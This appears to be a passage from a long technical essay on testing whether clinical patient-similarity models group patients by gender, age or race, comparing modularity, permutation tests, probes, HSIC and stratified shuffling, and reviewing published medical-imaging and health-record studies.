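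Suppose a clinic has 200 women and 200 men. In half of each group, risk follows anxiety, and in the other half it follows hopelessness, so gender is unrelated to the type of risk. Suppose also that events occur in 30% of the women whose risk follows anxiety, in 30% of the men whose risk follows hopelessness, and in 10% of the other patients. A study that includes only patients with events would have 40 women and 40 men, and risk would follow anxiety in 30 of the women but only 10 of the men. If a model gave patients with the same type of risk a similarity of 1 and all other pairs 0, grouping patients by gender would give a Q of about 0.12 in the study and about 0 in the whole clinic.

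Selection can also remove a real difference. If 150 of the women and 50 of the men were anxiety-driven, and the two event rates were swapped, the study would contain 15 women and 15 men of each type. Gender would then score about 0, despite being strongly related to the type of risk in the clinic. Selection preserves the pattern if, within each gender, it keeps the same proportion of both types.

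### The permutation test in the follow-up

Yacoby and colleagues supplied the missing baseline in October 2026, using their new model on 497 patients. The model's similarity measure combines the distance between two patients' codes with a comparison of their amplitudes, which set how far each patient's forecasts can depart from the shared average. They calculated modularity from all the combined similarities, before deleting any edges for display, and compared it with the scores of shuffled labels. They found no statistical evidence of demographic structure for any of the three lengths of training data.

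This is stronger evidence than the original scores because it has a suitable baseline, and an error in scaling Q would hardly affect it. It does not show whether the original graph had demographic structure, because both the model and the patients changed.

The test also uses fewer patients than the cohort size suggests, because the graphs include only those who had an event during the training period. Only 91 patients in the cohort had any event, so each graph contains at most 91. With so few patients, a permutation test can easily miss a moderate difference when one group is much smaller than another, and Yacoby and colleagues do not report an equivalence test that would rule out such a difference.

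Restricting the graph to patients with events in the training period again selects patients by outcome. Across the full cohort, the learned similarities divided patients into two distinct groups, those with events in that period and those without. If one demographic group had more such events, its members would fall disproportionately on one side of that division, which a graph of only the patients with events cannot show.

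Age also affects the new model's forecasts through its 35 inputs, which include whether the hospital site recruited the patient as an adult or an adolescent. This was not among the survey answers that Hang's model used. Because the input kernel is linear, it adds a term, which the similarity graph does not include, for any two surveys from patients in the age group represented by 1. Surveys from one such patient therefore influence another's forecasts more strongly than the patients' codes alone would imply.

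## What do other tests find, and when do they disagree with modularity?

Modularity averages over all pairs of patients, so it measures how much a label matters to similarity overall. Other tests for demographic patterns can give different answers for the same patients. The table compares four of them.

| Test | What the auditor does | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Trains a simple classifier to predict the label from each patient's coordinates | Any direction that separates the groups, however little it affects similarity | Patterns too complex for the classifier |
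| Neighbour share | Counts how many of each patient's k most similar patients have the same label | Grouping among the closest pairs | Differences between patients who are farther apart |
| Cramér's V | Clusters the patients without using labels, then measures the association between cluster and label | Labels that match the main clusters | Grouping inside a cluster |
| Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) | Checks whether pairs with the same label are more similar, using a different baseline from modularity | Differences in the groups' spread as well as their position | Weak patterns in small cohorts |

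### A label that a probe recovers almost perfectly

Suppose a model gives each patient 100 coordinates, which vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 within each sex. There are equal numbers of women and men, and their averages differ by 4 standard deviations on one coordinate and not at all on the other 99. The example is invented, and the calculations based on it here and below do not come from any study.

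A probe that uses the gender coordinate has an AUROC of Φ(4/√2), or 0.998, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probe that is not given that coordinate, and instead compares new patients with the average woman and the average man among 75 training patients, would still reach about 0.99.

The Gaussian kernel, exp(−d²/2w²), treats all 100 coordinates alike. The squared distance d² averages 200 for two patients of the same gender and 216 for a mixed pair, so gender adds only 8%. Averaging the kernel over the normally distributed coordinates gives

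within / between = exp(8/(w² + 2)).

The other 99 coordinates cancel because they lower both averages by the same factor. The last column of the table below gives the chance spread of Q for 75 patients, calculated with the earlier formula.

| w² | Average similarity, same gender | Average similarity, mixed | Within / between | Q | Standard deviations above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 1.02 | 0.005 | 20 |
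| 100 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 1.08 | 0.02 | 20 |
| 25 | 0.021 | 0.016 | 1.34 | 0.07 | 18 |

(With 75 patients, Q and its chance average are both about 0.007 lower than in a large cohort, which leaves the gap between them unchanged.)

With w² = 100, patients have only 52% of their similarity with patients of their own gender, although a probe can identify almost everyone's gender. Narrowing the kernel to w² = 25 more than triples Q, even though the patients' positions don't change. A permutation test would still detect gender easily at all three widths, so it would confirm the probe's finding that the space contains gender. Q also shows that gender has little effect on which patients count as alike.

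Modularity can also detect group structure that a linear probe misses. Suppose women form tight clusters at two opposite corners of a square and men at the other two. No straight line separates the genders, so a linear probe scores about 0.5, which is chance. But if the kernel is narrow compared with the square, almost all similarity is between patients in the same corner, and Q for gender is close to its maximum of 0.5.

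### Pruning weak edges can raise the score and weaken the evidence

Analysts often keep only the strongest edges. In the 100-coordinate example, same-gender pairs are only slightly closer on average, but they make up a much larger share of the very closest pairs. The table shows the results for 75 patients when the analyst keeps only the closest pairs and weights their edges equally.

| Edges kept | Share within gender | Q | Chance standard deviation | Standard deviations above chance |
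|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,775, weighted with w² = 100 | 52% | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 |
| Closest 10% | 72% | 0.22 | 0.028 | 8 |
| Closest 1% (28 edges) | 79% | 0.29 | 0.094 | 3 |

Pruning raises Q more than tenfold, but it discards most of the data, so the spread of Q expected by chance grows by an even larger factor. An auditor would conclude from Q alone that pruning had revealed strong structure, but from the p-value alone that it had weakened the pattern.

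The right graph to audit is the one the model uses. If a model forecasts from every other patient, weighted by similarity, the full graph shows how much it relies on patients of each gender. If a system instead retrieves the ten most similar past patients, the pruned graph is closer to what clinicians see.

### The share of nearest neighbours

For a retrieval system, an auditor can directly measure what share of each patient's k nearest neighbours belong to that patient's group. Changing the width of a Gaussian kernel does not affect this share if all coordinates have the same width, because the neighbours stay in the same order. In a large cohort with the 100 coordinates above, about 74% of the nearest tenth of patients would share a patient's gender, as would about 82% of the nearest hundredth.

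The share of same-group neighbours expected by chance depends on the group's size. In a cohort of 75 with groups of 64 and 11, it is 63/74, or 85%, for a patient in the larger group and 10/74, or 14%, for a patient in the smaller group. An average over all patients mostly reflects the larger group, so each group needs its own figure.

The choice of k also limits the score. A patient in the group of 11 has only ten possible neighbours from that group, so with k = 20, at most 50% of the patient's neighbours can come from it. In the earlier six-patient graph, every patient's two nearest neighbours are similar in age to that patient. But with k = 5, each patient's neighbours are all the other patients, so any label that splits the patients into two groups of three scores 40%, which is the chance level.

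One patient can be among another's nearest neighbours without the reverse being true. A patient near the middle of the space can be on many other patients' nearest-neighbour lists, and a group with many such patients influences more forecasts. De Oliveira and Berton studied this in *A Comparative Analysis of Graph Construction Methods for Fairness*, using data on income, reoffending and credit. They connected each person to the k most similar people, then tried two alternatives. One kept mainly edges between people on each other's lists, and the other connected the least-connected people first.

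The ordinary method produced the largest gap between groups in the average number of connections. Its predictions also had a slightly worse average disparate impact, which is the ratio of the groups' rates of favourable predictions (1 means equal rates). Its average was 0.816, against 0.828 and 0.827 for the other two methods, but it did not have the worst ratio for every attribute.

Comparing patients with their nearest neighbours can also show whether something other than demographics organises a space. In *Compensating trajectory bias for unsupervised patient stratification using adversarial recurrent neural networks* (2021), Javer, Parsons and colleagues divided hospital records into as many as 22 periods of 90 days and counted how many contained data for each patient. They compared each patient's count with the counts of that patient's nearest neighbours in a model's internal space.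 With a standard neural network, the typical difference was only about one period, so the network had placed patients with similar amounts of data together. Training the network to hide the amount of data raised the difference to 2.78 periods.

A difference in record length between women and men could produce a gender pattern, as with survey counts in the suicide-risk study. An auditor can test for this by applying the same neighbour comparison to the amount of data each patient has.

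### Clusters and Cramér's V

Many studies publish patient clusters rather than pairwise similarities. An auditor can then count how many members of each group fall in each cluster and summarise the table with Cramér's V,

V = √(χ²/(n(k − 1))).

χ² measures how far the counts are from those expected if clusters and groups were unrelated, n is the number of patients, and k is now the smaller of the number of clusters and the number of groups. V is 0 when every cluster has the same demographic mix. With two groups, V is 1 when every cluster contains only one group.

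V is usually above 0 by chance alone. In the six-patient graph, the clusters are the younger and older trios, so V is 1 for age. For gender it is 0.33, the lowest possible value even though it looks moderate, because three women cannot divide evenly between two clusters. With 75 patients, five clusters and two groups, a typical value for an unrelated label is 0.23. Shuffling the labels gives the right comparison for V too.

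V can also miss a pattern that modularity detects. Suppose patients have one of two illnesses, and each illness affects equal numbers of women and men. Similarity is 0.9 for pairs with the same illness and gender, 0.5 for pairs with only the same illness, and 0.1 for all other pairs. Dividing patients by illness is better than dividing them into four groups by illness and gender, because it gives a modularity of 0.375 rather than 0.31. If the clusters are the two illnesses, V for gender is 0. Yet same-gender pairs are on average 1.67 times as similar as mixed-gender pairs, and Q for gender is 0.125.

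Published clusters can differ strongly in age. Xian, Grabowska and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer patient embedding using electronic health records enables patient stratification*, applied a model trained on diagnosis and procedure codes to 2,837 people with colorectal cancer and found four clusters, with median ages at onset of 51, 60, 62 and 72. The youngest cluster, which they describe as a subgroup of female patients, was associated with HIV and pregnancy complications. The oldest was associated with heart disease and diabetes.

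These clusters differ in demographics at least partly because the illnesses vary by demographic group. Xian's group adjusted for age, race, ethnicity and hospital site when comparing illnesses between clusters, but formed the clusters from unadjusted records.

### HSIC is modularity with a different baseline

HSIC tests whether two sets of similarities are related. In an audit, one set comes from the model, and the other is 1 for pairs with the same label and 0 for other pairs. Let Kᵢⱼ be the similarity of patients i and j, rᵢ the average similarity of patient i to everyone, r the average over all pairs, and n the number of patients. Then

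HSIC = (1/n²) × sum over same-group pairs of (Kᵢⱼ − rᵢ − rⱼ + r)

Q = (1/(n²r)) × sum over same-group pairs of (Kᵢⱼ − rᵢrⱼ/r).

(Both sums count each pair in both directions. To keep the algebra simple, both also treat patients' similarities to themselves in the same way, although graphs usually omit them.)

Apart from the factor 1/r, the formulas differ only in the expected similarity they subtract. HSIC calculates it by adding the two patients' average similarities and subtracting the overall average r, while modularity multiplies the two averages and divides by r. If all patients have the same average similarity to everyone, both expected values equal r, and HSIC equals r times Q.

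For two groups, the difference takes a simple form. Let p be the first group's share of the patients, a and b the average similarities within the groups, and c the average between them:

HSIC = 2p²(1 − p)²(a + b − 2c)

Q = 2p²(1 − p)²(ab − c²)/r².

HSIC is therefore 0 when the similarity between groups equals the arithmetic mean of a and b, while Q is 0 when it equals their geometric mean, √(ab), which is lower unless a and b are equal. In the earlier example, the average similarity is 0.8 between women, 0.2 between men and 0.4 in mixed pairs. The geometric mean is also 0.4, so Q is 0. The arithmetic mean is 0.5, so HSIC is positive (0.025).

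HSIC would detect women clustering tightly in the middle of a wide scatter of men, because it counts the difference in spread as dependence on the label. Modularity corrects for part of that difference. An auditor might not want to count the difference if a group clusters tightly only because it has less data, as could happen in the suicide-risk model.

HSIC's size depends on the kernel, and it has no fixed maximum like modularity's, so auditors usually compare it with the values they get after shuffling the labels. In the 100-coordinate example, women and men have the same average similarity to everyone, and HSIC and modularity would give practically the same p-value.

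### Probes usually recover demographics from health records

Probes have been the more common test in medicine. In an early study, *Learning and DiSentangling Patient Static Information from Time-series Electronic HEalth Record (STEER)*, Liao and Voldman (2023) used records from 38,766 intensive-care patients. They trained networks to predict death in hospital or organ failure from measurements over time, without demographic data. They then trained new models, the probes, to predict patients' characteristics from the networks' internal numbers.

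| Attribute | AUROC from the original measurements | Highest AUROC from a network's internal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.857 | 0.851 |
| Age, above or below 67 | 0.876 | 0.869 |
| Self-reported race | 0.833 | 0.810 |

The networks kept nearly all the demographic information that their inputs contained, although they were not trained to do so. The results partly carried over, without retraining, to a second database, where the AUROC for sex ranged from 0.65 to 0.73.

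Later work found similar information in other kinds of records. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, and *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) recovered sex, age group and race from tissue slides. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) found that, in language models reading hospital discharge summaries, a single internal feature separated Black from white patients with an AUROC of 0.63 in a smaller model and 0.72 in a larger one. That feature responds to references to African-American ethnicity, so it may partly detect race mentioned in the text.

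Diagnoses can also carry demographic information. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), which examines a model trained on diagnosis histories, notes that each diagnosis has a characteristic patient age distribution. A probe could therefore predict age from a model that represents only diagnoses.

*Can we generate portable representations for clinical time series data using LLMs?* (2026) reports a different result. It used a language model to summarise hospital measurements and turned the summaries into coordinates. Gender classifiers trained on these coordinates, and on those from three other methods, predicted the same gender for every test patient. The paper interprets this to mean that the coordinates predict gender at close to chance level.

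That conclusion is stronger than the result supports. A classifier can predict "male" for everyone and still give men higher scores than women, in which case its AUROC would be well above 0.5. All four methods failed in the same way, which could also be due to a problem with the classifiers. The age errors better support the paper's narrower claim that the new method reveals no more than the others, since the new method's errors were similar or larger.

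A failed linear probe is also weak evidence that demographic information is absent. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) warns that a probe's accuracy depends on its capacity and does not guarantee protection against stronger classifiers. In *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026), which used eye images, linear probes scored at or slightly below chance (AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.49) after a procedure to remove linear traces of age and sex. A small neural network still recovered whether patients were 60 or older, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.80.

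A probe can recover an attribute even when the model doesn't rely on it. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* found that sex was the most recoverable of 24 patient attributes, with an AUROC of 0.942, but contributed less than 0.001 on average to predicting findings on the X-rays.

### Thirteen tests on the same chest X-rays

In *SHORTKIT-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) compared 13 tests for demographic patterns, none of them modularity, on the internal numbers of chest X-ray models. They used seven models on one dataset and four on another. For some of the tests, the table shows how many of these 11 model-dataset pairs each test flagged.

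| Test | Sex | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Clustering | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Geometric test | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test of each dimension separately | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The results for sex resemble the 100-coordinate example. On one model with 768 dimensions, a probe identified sex with an F1 score of 0.99, where 1 is perfect, but neither the geometric test nor the tests of separate dimensions flagged sex.

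Cajas and colleagues suggest that linear probes miss race because these models represent it in a weaker or non-linear form. But *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) reports that linear probes on one of the same models, RAD-DINO, reached AUROCs of 0.78 for race and 0.90 for age on images from the same dataset. A simpler explanation is that the probes in *SHORTKIT-ML* found some information about race and age, but not enough to pass a fixed threshold.

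Some of the other tests are unreliable. In artificial data with no demographic pattern, three of the 13 tests always reported one. The geometric test also did so at 256 or more dimensions, yet it flagged none of the real models, so its negative results do not show that a pattern is absent. Cajas and colleagues recommend excluding the three tests that always report a pattern and relying on agreement among several of the rest. Agreement is stronger evidence when each test has first passed a check with shuffled labels, because a miscalibrated test otherwise counts as much as any other.

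### Two clinical studies of similarity by sex, age and ethnicity

Few clinical studies have tested whether patient similarity follows demographic groups. Wang, Bendayan and colleagues (2022) did so with modularity in *Patient-centric characterization of multimorbidity trajectories in patients with severe mental illnesses*. They identified 7,728 people in south London with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder and linked them to hospital admissions across England. Their network connected 7,116 of these patients to 848 diagnoses. They converted this into a network of patients joined by shared diagnoses, then calculated its modularity by gender and ethnicity.

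They concluded that patients of the same gender or ethnicity tend to have the same conditions. Here, two patients count as similar if they share a recorded diagnosis. No trained model is involved, so the result shows that demographic structure can exist in the records before any model learns from them.

Wang and colleagues put the modularity scores in the article's supplement and do not say in the main text how they compare with chance. For network properties in general, they describe a baseline that swaps diagnoses between patients while keeping each patient's number of diagnoses and each diagnosis's number of patients. They report using 1,000 networks randomized this way to test age at first diagnosis of the mental illness. Patients who shared conditions were closer in this age than expected by chance (p < 0.001).

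This baseline suits their network because the swaps preserve how common each diagnosis is and how many diagnoses each patient has, either of which alone can lead two patients to share a diagnosis. Shuffling gender or ethnicity labels would also be a valid test for those attributes.

In a cohort this large, the size of the score matters more than its p-value. If c, the relative spread of the similarities, is 3, the standard deviation of Q expected by chance is 0.0003. A gender score of 0.005 would then be about 17 standard deviations above chance, but if the two groups were equal in size, patients of the same gender would be only 2% more similar than patients of different genders.

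Patients also share some diagnoses because of their anatomy. The researchers excluded the pregnancy chapter of the diagnosis codes but kept chapters that include diseases of the reproductive organs, which can link patients only to others of the same sex. Recalculating the score without the codes for these diseases would show how much they contribute.

In *DeepASD*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) examined the similarities their model had learned between people. The model diagnoses autism from brain scans, measures of scan quality and demographic information. They applied it to 871 people, 403 of them with autism, and displayed the pairwise similarities as heatmaps sorted by sex and by age. Similarity by sex and age was not visible in the original data but became clearer after training. They concluded that the learned similarity was highly correlated with both attributes and that this demonstrated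 sex and age bias in autism diagnosis.

The heatmaps do not establish this. The model's inputs included demographic information, so finding it in the similarities is unsurprising. The model was also trained to separate people with autism from those without it. If the two groups have different proportions of men, separating them will make people of the same sex more similar on average, even if the model ignores sex within each group.

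Chen and colleagues judged the pattern by eye, without a score or a random baseline. One could test whether sex structures the similarity beyond its link with diagnosis by calculating Q for sex, then recalculating it after shuffling the sex labels separately among people with and without autism. Retraining the model without the demographic inputs would show how much of the pattern comes from the scans.

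## If demographic groups do structure the similarity, is the model biased?

The *DeepASD* researchers saw that their model's learned similarity followed sex and age, and concluded that autism diagnosis is biased. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. Patients in the same group are more alike in the graph than chance would make them.
2. The pattern comes from something the model should not learn from.
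3. The model's predictions depend on the pattern.
4. This dependence leaves some patients worse off without a medical reason.

A permutation test can support only the first premise. The others need evidence beyond the graph, because very different causes can produce the same pattern.

### Where demographic structure comes from

Some demographic structure is desirable. Glaucoma becomes far more common with age, and *Shortcut or Overlap?* notes that ageing and glaucoma both change the optic disc, the part of the retina where the optic nerve leaves the eye. A good similarity model for eye disease should therefore rate older patients as somewhat more like one another than like younger patients. A score of zero for age would probably mean that the model had missed something.

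Groups can also differ in their mix of diagnoses. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* gives an example from breast samples at Mount Sinai, a New York health system. People aged 20 to 34 made up 30.3% of cases in a cluster of fibroadenomas, which are benign lumps, but 10.2% of all breast cases. People aged 75 or over made up 23.6% of invasive cancers but 12.5% of all breast cases. A model that recognised only these two diagnoses would partly separate younger from older patients without representing age.

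Hospitals and equipment also affect the images a model learns from. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes models that predicted pneumonia by learning where a chest X-ray came from. If two hospitals serve different populations, a model that groups patients by hospital will also group them by race or age. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites Lotter's finding that the settings used to take an X-ray affect how well AI recognises race.

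Unequal access to care affects what the records contain. Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues (2026) point out in *A pipeline for enabling path-specific causal fairness in observational health data* that health systems collect data only when people use them, and that groups differ in their access to care and trust in it. The Mount Sinai researchers cite evidence that doctors biopsy psoriasis, a skin disease, at different rates in different racial and ethnic groups. Skin samples from two groups could therefore show different forms of the disease because of how doctors chose whom to biopsy.

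Questionnaires raise a similar problem when groups understand an item differently. Suppose a depression questionnaire asks about crying, and women report it more often than equally depressed men. A model that compares answers would rate women as more similar to one another than to men who are just as depressed. The suicide-risk model relies entirely on self-ratings from 0 to 10, and a 15-year-old's 7 for hopelessness may not mean the same as a 50-year-old's.

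Finally, a model can use group membership as a shortcut, a pattern that helps it predict the training data but isn't a sign of the illness. *Shortcut or Overlap?* analyses PAPILA, a set of eye images in which the healthy people are younger than the people with glaucoma. Among the healthy eyes, the ten with the highest glaucoma scores belonged to people 15 years older than the ten with the lowest scores. The two sets had similar cup-to-disc ratios, a measurement of the optic disc that doctors use to detect glaucoma. With ten eyes in each set, the comparison could easily have missed a modest difference in this ratio.

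### Recovering demographics from 1.3 million tissue slides

The Mount Sinai study, published in November 2026, is the largest attempt to separate some of these sources. The researchers analysed 1,302,440 slides of stained tissue from 257,322 patients, covering 25 organs. They used an existing pathology model to turn small tiles of each slide into lists of numbers. For each organ, they trained networks to combine a case's tiles and predict sex, age group or self-reported race. They excluded organs such as the prostate and ovary from the sex predictions, which left 69 combinations of organ and attribute.

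| Mean AUROC across organs | Sex | Age group | Self-reported race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.828 | 0.733 | 0.662 |
| Balanced classes | 0.822 | 0.726 | 0.644 |
| Balanced groups drawn at random | 0.702 | 0.670 | 0.607 |
| Balanced groups with similar diagnoses | 0.697 | 0.653 | 0.594 |

(The 0.670 is calculated here from the reported difference of 0.017. The last two age figures use different age classes in some organs, so they are not comparable with the first two.)

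The averages hide large differences between organs. Under ordinary training, the AUROC for sex was 0.970 in stomach tissue but 0.594 in the pancreas. The AUROC for race ranged from 0.526 in the pancreas to 0.793 in skin.

The researchers resampled the training cases so that each sex, age group or race appeared equally often. The average AUROCs barely fell, which rules out unequal group sizes as the main explanation. Unequal sizes did contribute a little for race, whose AUROC fell in all 25 organs.

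Balancing does not control for diagnosis, so the researchers clustered cases by the wording of their diagnoses, separately for each organ, and recalculated the AUROCs using only comparisons within a cluster. This removes easy comparisons, such as an older person's breast cancer against a younger person's fibroadenoma. The average AUROCs fell by 0.022 for age, 0.012 for race and 0.010 for sex, so differences between these broad diagnoses explain only a small part of the signal.

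Dividing the test cases into smaller sets could have lowered the scores by itself. To check, the researchers assigned the cluster labels to cases at random and repeated the calculation. This control stayed within 0.001 of zero on average, which rules out the division as the cause of the drop. Because the control shuffles diagnosis clusters rather than demographic labels, it does not test whether the demographic scores exceed chance.

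The networks could still have learned to use diagnoses during training, so the researchers trained new networks on small groups of cases. Each group contained one case from every demographic class, all from the same diagnosis cluster. For sex, the average fell to 0.697, compared with 0.822 for balanced classes. Networks trained on groups drawn from all diagnoses reached 0.702, so nearly all of the fall came from training in groups, and the restriction to similar diagnoses added only 0.005. As in the suicide-risk study, a comparison with random groups prevented a misleading conclusion, in this case that diagnosis had a large effect.

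This control also shares a weakness with the suicide-risk study, because the random groups came from one large pool, while the diagnosis groups came from separate, smaller ones. Some clusters had too few cases of a class to be used. Random clusters of the same sizes would show whether the remaining differences of 0.005 to 0.017 come from diagnosis or from the smaller pools.

Much of the signal remained in some organs when the training groups had similar diagnoses, with AUROCs of 0.865 for sex in stomach tissue, 0.816 for age in breast tissue and 0.728 for race in skin. The researchers suggest, but did not test, explanations including differences between the sexes in stomach cancer subtypes, the shrinking of milk-producing tissue with age, and skin pigmentation. Their diagnosis clusters also leave out much of a patient's clinical history and doctors' reasons for taking a sample.

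The researchers state that recovering an attribute does not show that a clinical model uses it. They trained their networks to predict demographics and did not examine any model trained to diagnose disease. A diagnostic model given the same slides could ignore the features that reveal sex. The results show in which organs a model could use demographics, and so where testing whether one does is worthwhile.

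### Shuffling labels within a diagnosis or hospital

An auditor can test whether gender structures the similarity graph beyond the effect of diagnosis, without retraining the model, by shuffling gender labels only among patients with the same diagnosis. This is called a stratified permutation test. An ordinary permutation test shuffles the labels among all patients, so it can also detect structure that exists only because women and men have different diagnoses.

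Each diagnosis then keeps its numbers of women and men. If diagnosis a has wₐ women, and Kₐᵦ is the average similarity between patients with diagnoses a and b, the expected weight among women after such a shuffle is

sum over a of wₐ(wₐ − 1)Kₐₐ + sum over a ≠ b of wₐwᵦKₐᵦ.

The formula for men is the same. These weights depend only on how many women and men have each diagnosis and how similar the diagnoses are. The auditor calculates Q on the whole graph, as in the ordinary test. If the shuffled scores average well above zero, the mix of diagnoses can produce that much modularity by itself.

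In an invented example, 80 patients each have one of two diagnoses. The first diagnosis group has 30 women and 10 men, and the second has 10 women and 30 men. Patients with different diagnoses have a similarity of 0.2.

| Similarity of patients with the same diagnosis | Q for gender | Average Q, labels shuffled among everyone | Average Q, labels shuffled within diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for every pair | 0.066 | −0.006 | 0.066 |
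| 0.9 for the same gender, 0.7 for mixed pairs | 0.113 | −0.006 | 0.067 |

In the first row, ordinary shuffles would reach 0.066 only about 15 times in a million, which would normally be very strong evidence of gender structure. But every shuffle within diagnosis also gives exactly 0.066, so the p-value is 1 and diagnosis explains the whole pattern. In the second row, the mix of diagnoses explains 0.067 of the score. The other 0.046 comes from patients with the same diagnosis being more alike when they also share a gender.

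The same procedure works for hospitals, or for combinations of hospital and diagnosis, but finer divisions leave fewer labels to shuffle within each one. A hospital that treated only women contributes nothing to a test of gender. In the suicide-risk study, each service recruited only adolescents or only adults, so shuffling those labels within a service would change nothing, and no permutation test could separate the effect of being an adolescent from the effect of the service.

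Controlling for too little can also mislead. In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma applied similar reasoning to disease classifiers by removing the directions in each model's internal space that correspond to age and sex, then retraining the classifier. Accuracy fell in all 12 combinations of model, disease and dataset. The classifiers may have used age and sex to guess the diagnosis, or the disease may change an image in the same way as ageing does, so that removing age also removes signs of disease.

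To distinguish these, Sharma repeated the test on pairs of sick and healthy patients of similar age and subtracted the loss caused by removing directions built from shuffled demographics. In four combinations, a small loss remained, which an auditor could have mistaken for an effect of the disease itself. This loss disappeared when the pairs were also matched on sex. PAPILA had only 79 age-matched pairs, too few to match on sex as well.

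Sharma uses the word "shortcut" for each loss that disappears after matching. That word fits PAPILA, where the age gap between sick and healthy people reflects how its creators assembled the dataset. But the loss would also disappear if a classifier used age as a genuine risk factor, because matching removes every association between age and diagnosis. The test therefore cannot show whether the use of age is justified.

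### When the control removes the bias itself

The first row of the table could also describe a clinic that discriminates. Suppose all 80 patients have the same heart disease. Clinicians recognise it in 30 of the 40 men but only 10 of the 40 women, and record anxiety for everyone else. If the model learns similarity from the recorded diagnoses, the graph and all the scores are the same as before. Shuffling within diagnosis again gives a p-value of 1. The auditor would conclude that gender plays no role beyond diagnosis, but the model would base its forecasts for 30 women with heart disease mainly on patients whose records show anxiety.

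Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, warn that systematic misdiagnosis of a group can corrupt a dataset's labels. They note that resampling patients cannot correct this and that someone would have to label the data again. Similarly, if discrimination sends one group mainly to a hospital with poor equipment, shuffling within hospitals discounts the effects of that discrimination.

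Kashyap and colleagues offer a way to think about this choice by separating three routes that can link an attribute such as race to a predicted outcome. The direct route bypasses the rest of the data. The indirect route passes through the clinical record, which includes diagnoses, drugs and procedures. The spurious route arises from factors associated with both race and the outcome, which they represent with measures such as how often a person visits a doctor. Shuffling within diagnosis discounts any link that passes through the diagnosis, whether or not that link is fair.

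They argue that the people building a model must decide which routes to correct for each disease, based on known disparities in its treatment. An auditor can report the ordinary and stratified tests together, then check the recorded diagnoses against evidence that depends less on a clinician's judgement. In the heart disease example, blood tests or later heart attacks could show that many of the women diagnosed with anxiety had the same illness as the men.

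### Containing an attribute is different from using it

Group structure in a graph is stronger evidence about a model's predictions if the model uses the graph to make them. The suicide-risk model uses its similarities to make forecasts, so gender structure in its graph would be evidence that gender affects those forecasts, at least for patients with little data of their own. In many other audits, researchers build the graph afterwards from a network's internal numbers. Group structure in that graph may not affect predictions, because the network's final layer, which makes them, may give no weight to the numbers that separate the groups.

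This debate grew out of work on medical images. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that networks could recognise patients' self-reported race from scans. An earlier version, *Reading Race* (2021), reports an AUROC of 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.87 on scans from another source. According to Glocker and colleagues, Gichoya's group also recovered race from networks trained only to detect disease, and concluded that such networks risk using race in their decisions.

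Glocker and colleagues repeated that test on a disease-detection network and on two networks that had not been trained on medical data. Features from the disease-detection network gave AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.80 for race. A network trained on everyday photographs did almost as well, at 0.77 to 0.79, and one with random, untrained weights reached 0.67 to 0.75. The images contain information about race, and many ways of processing them preserve it. Recovering race from a disease model's features therefore does not show that the model learned to extract it.

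In another experiment, Glocker's group trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together, and sex became the largest source of variation in its internal space. A similarity graph built from that space would probably have a high Q for sex. Yet the network detected disease about as well as one trained on disease alone, and the group saw no obvious sex pattern in its disease scores.

The detailed results are less reassuring. On one dataset, the disease-only network wrongly classified 20% of both ill women and ill men as healthy, while the combined network did so for 23% of the women and 18% of the men. On a second dataset, the disease-only network had a gap of 2 percentage points between the sexes, and the combined network had none. Strong sex structure may therefore have affected predictions in one case, but it did not consistently make them less equal.

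The training data can affect a model's bias more than how strongly the model encodes age. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, trained models to detect fluid around the lungs and varied how strongly they encoded age. Among models whose encodings predicted age to within about nine years, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of life when the sick and healthy patients in the training data had similar ages. The difference rose to 47% when the sick patients were about 11 years older.

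*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* reports a similar result for 24 patient attributes. The researchers removed each attribute from the models' internal numbers and measured how much worse the models became at detecting ten findings. Heart failure (AUROC 0.774) was harder to recover from these numbers than sex, but removing it caused the largest loss, 0.018. The strength of an attribute's association with a finding explained about half of the variation in these losses, and how recoverable the attribute was explained less than an additional 1%.

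A more direct test changes the attribute and checks whether the prediction changes. In *AI alignment in medical imaging*, Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026) use a generative model to produce versions of an X-ray that differ in the patient's sex or race but keep the signs of disease. On artificial data, their test detected 96.1% of biased models but also flagged 22.0% of fair ones, so a positive result needs confirmation. The test also depends on the generator changing nothing else in the image.

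For a model that borrows data from similar patients, an auditor could withhold some of the other women's data when forecasting for a woman, then withhold the same amount of men's data instead. If withholding the women's data changed the forecasts much more, the forecasts would depend on the gender structure in the graph.

Even a prediction that depends on a demographic attribute can be justified. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* gives the example of sex, which is a direct causal factor in breast cancer, and argues that a model should rely on an attribute in proportion to its true causal effect instead of ignoring it. Brown and colleagues found that unequal performance can have causes other than a model's encoding of demographics. Their skin-disease model detected acne less reliably in older patients, but changing how strongly it encoded age did not systematically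 change the disparity.

### The case for treating recoverable attributes as a risk

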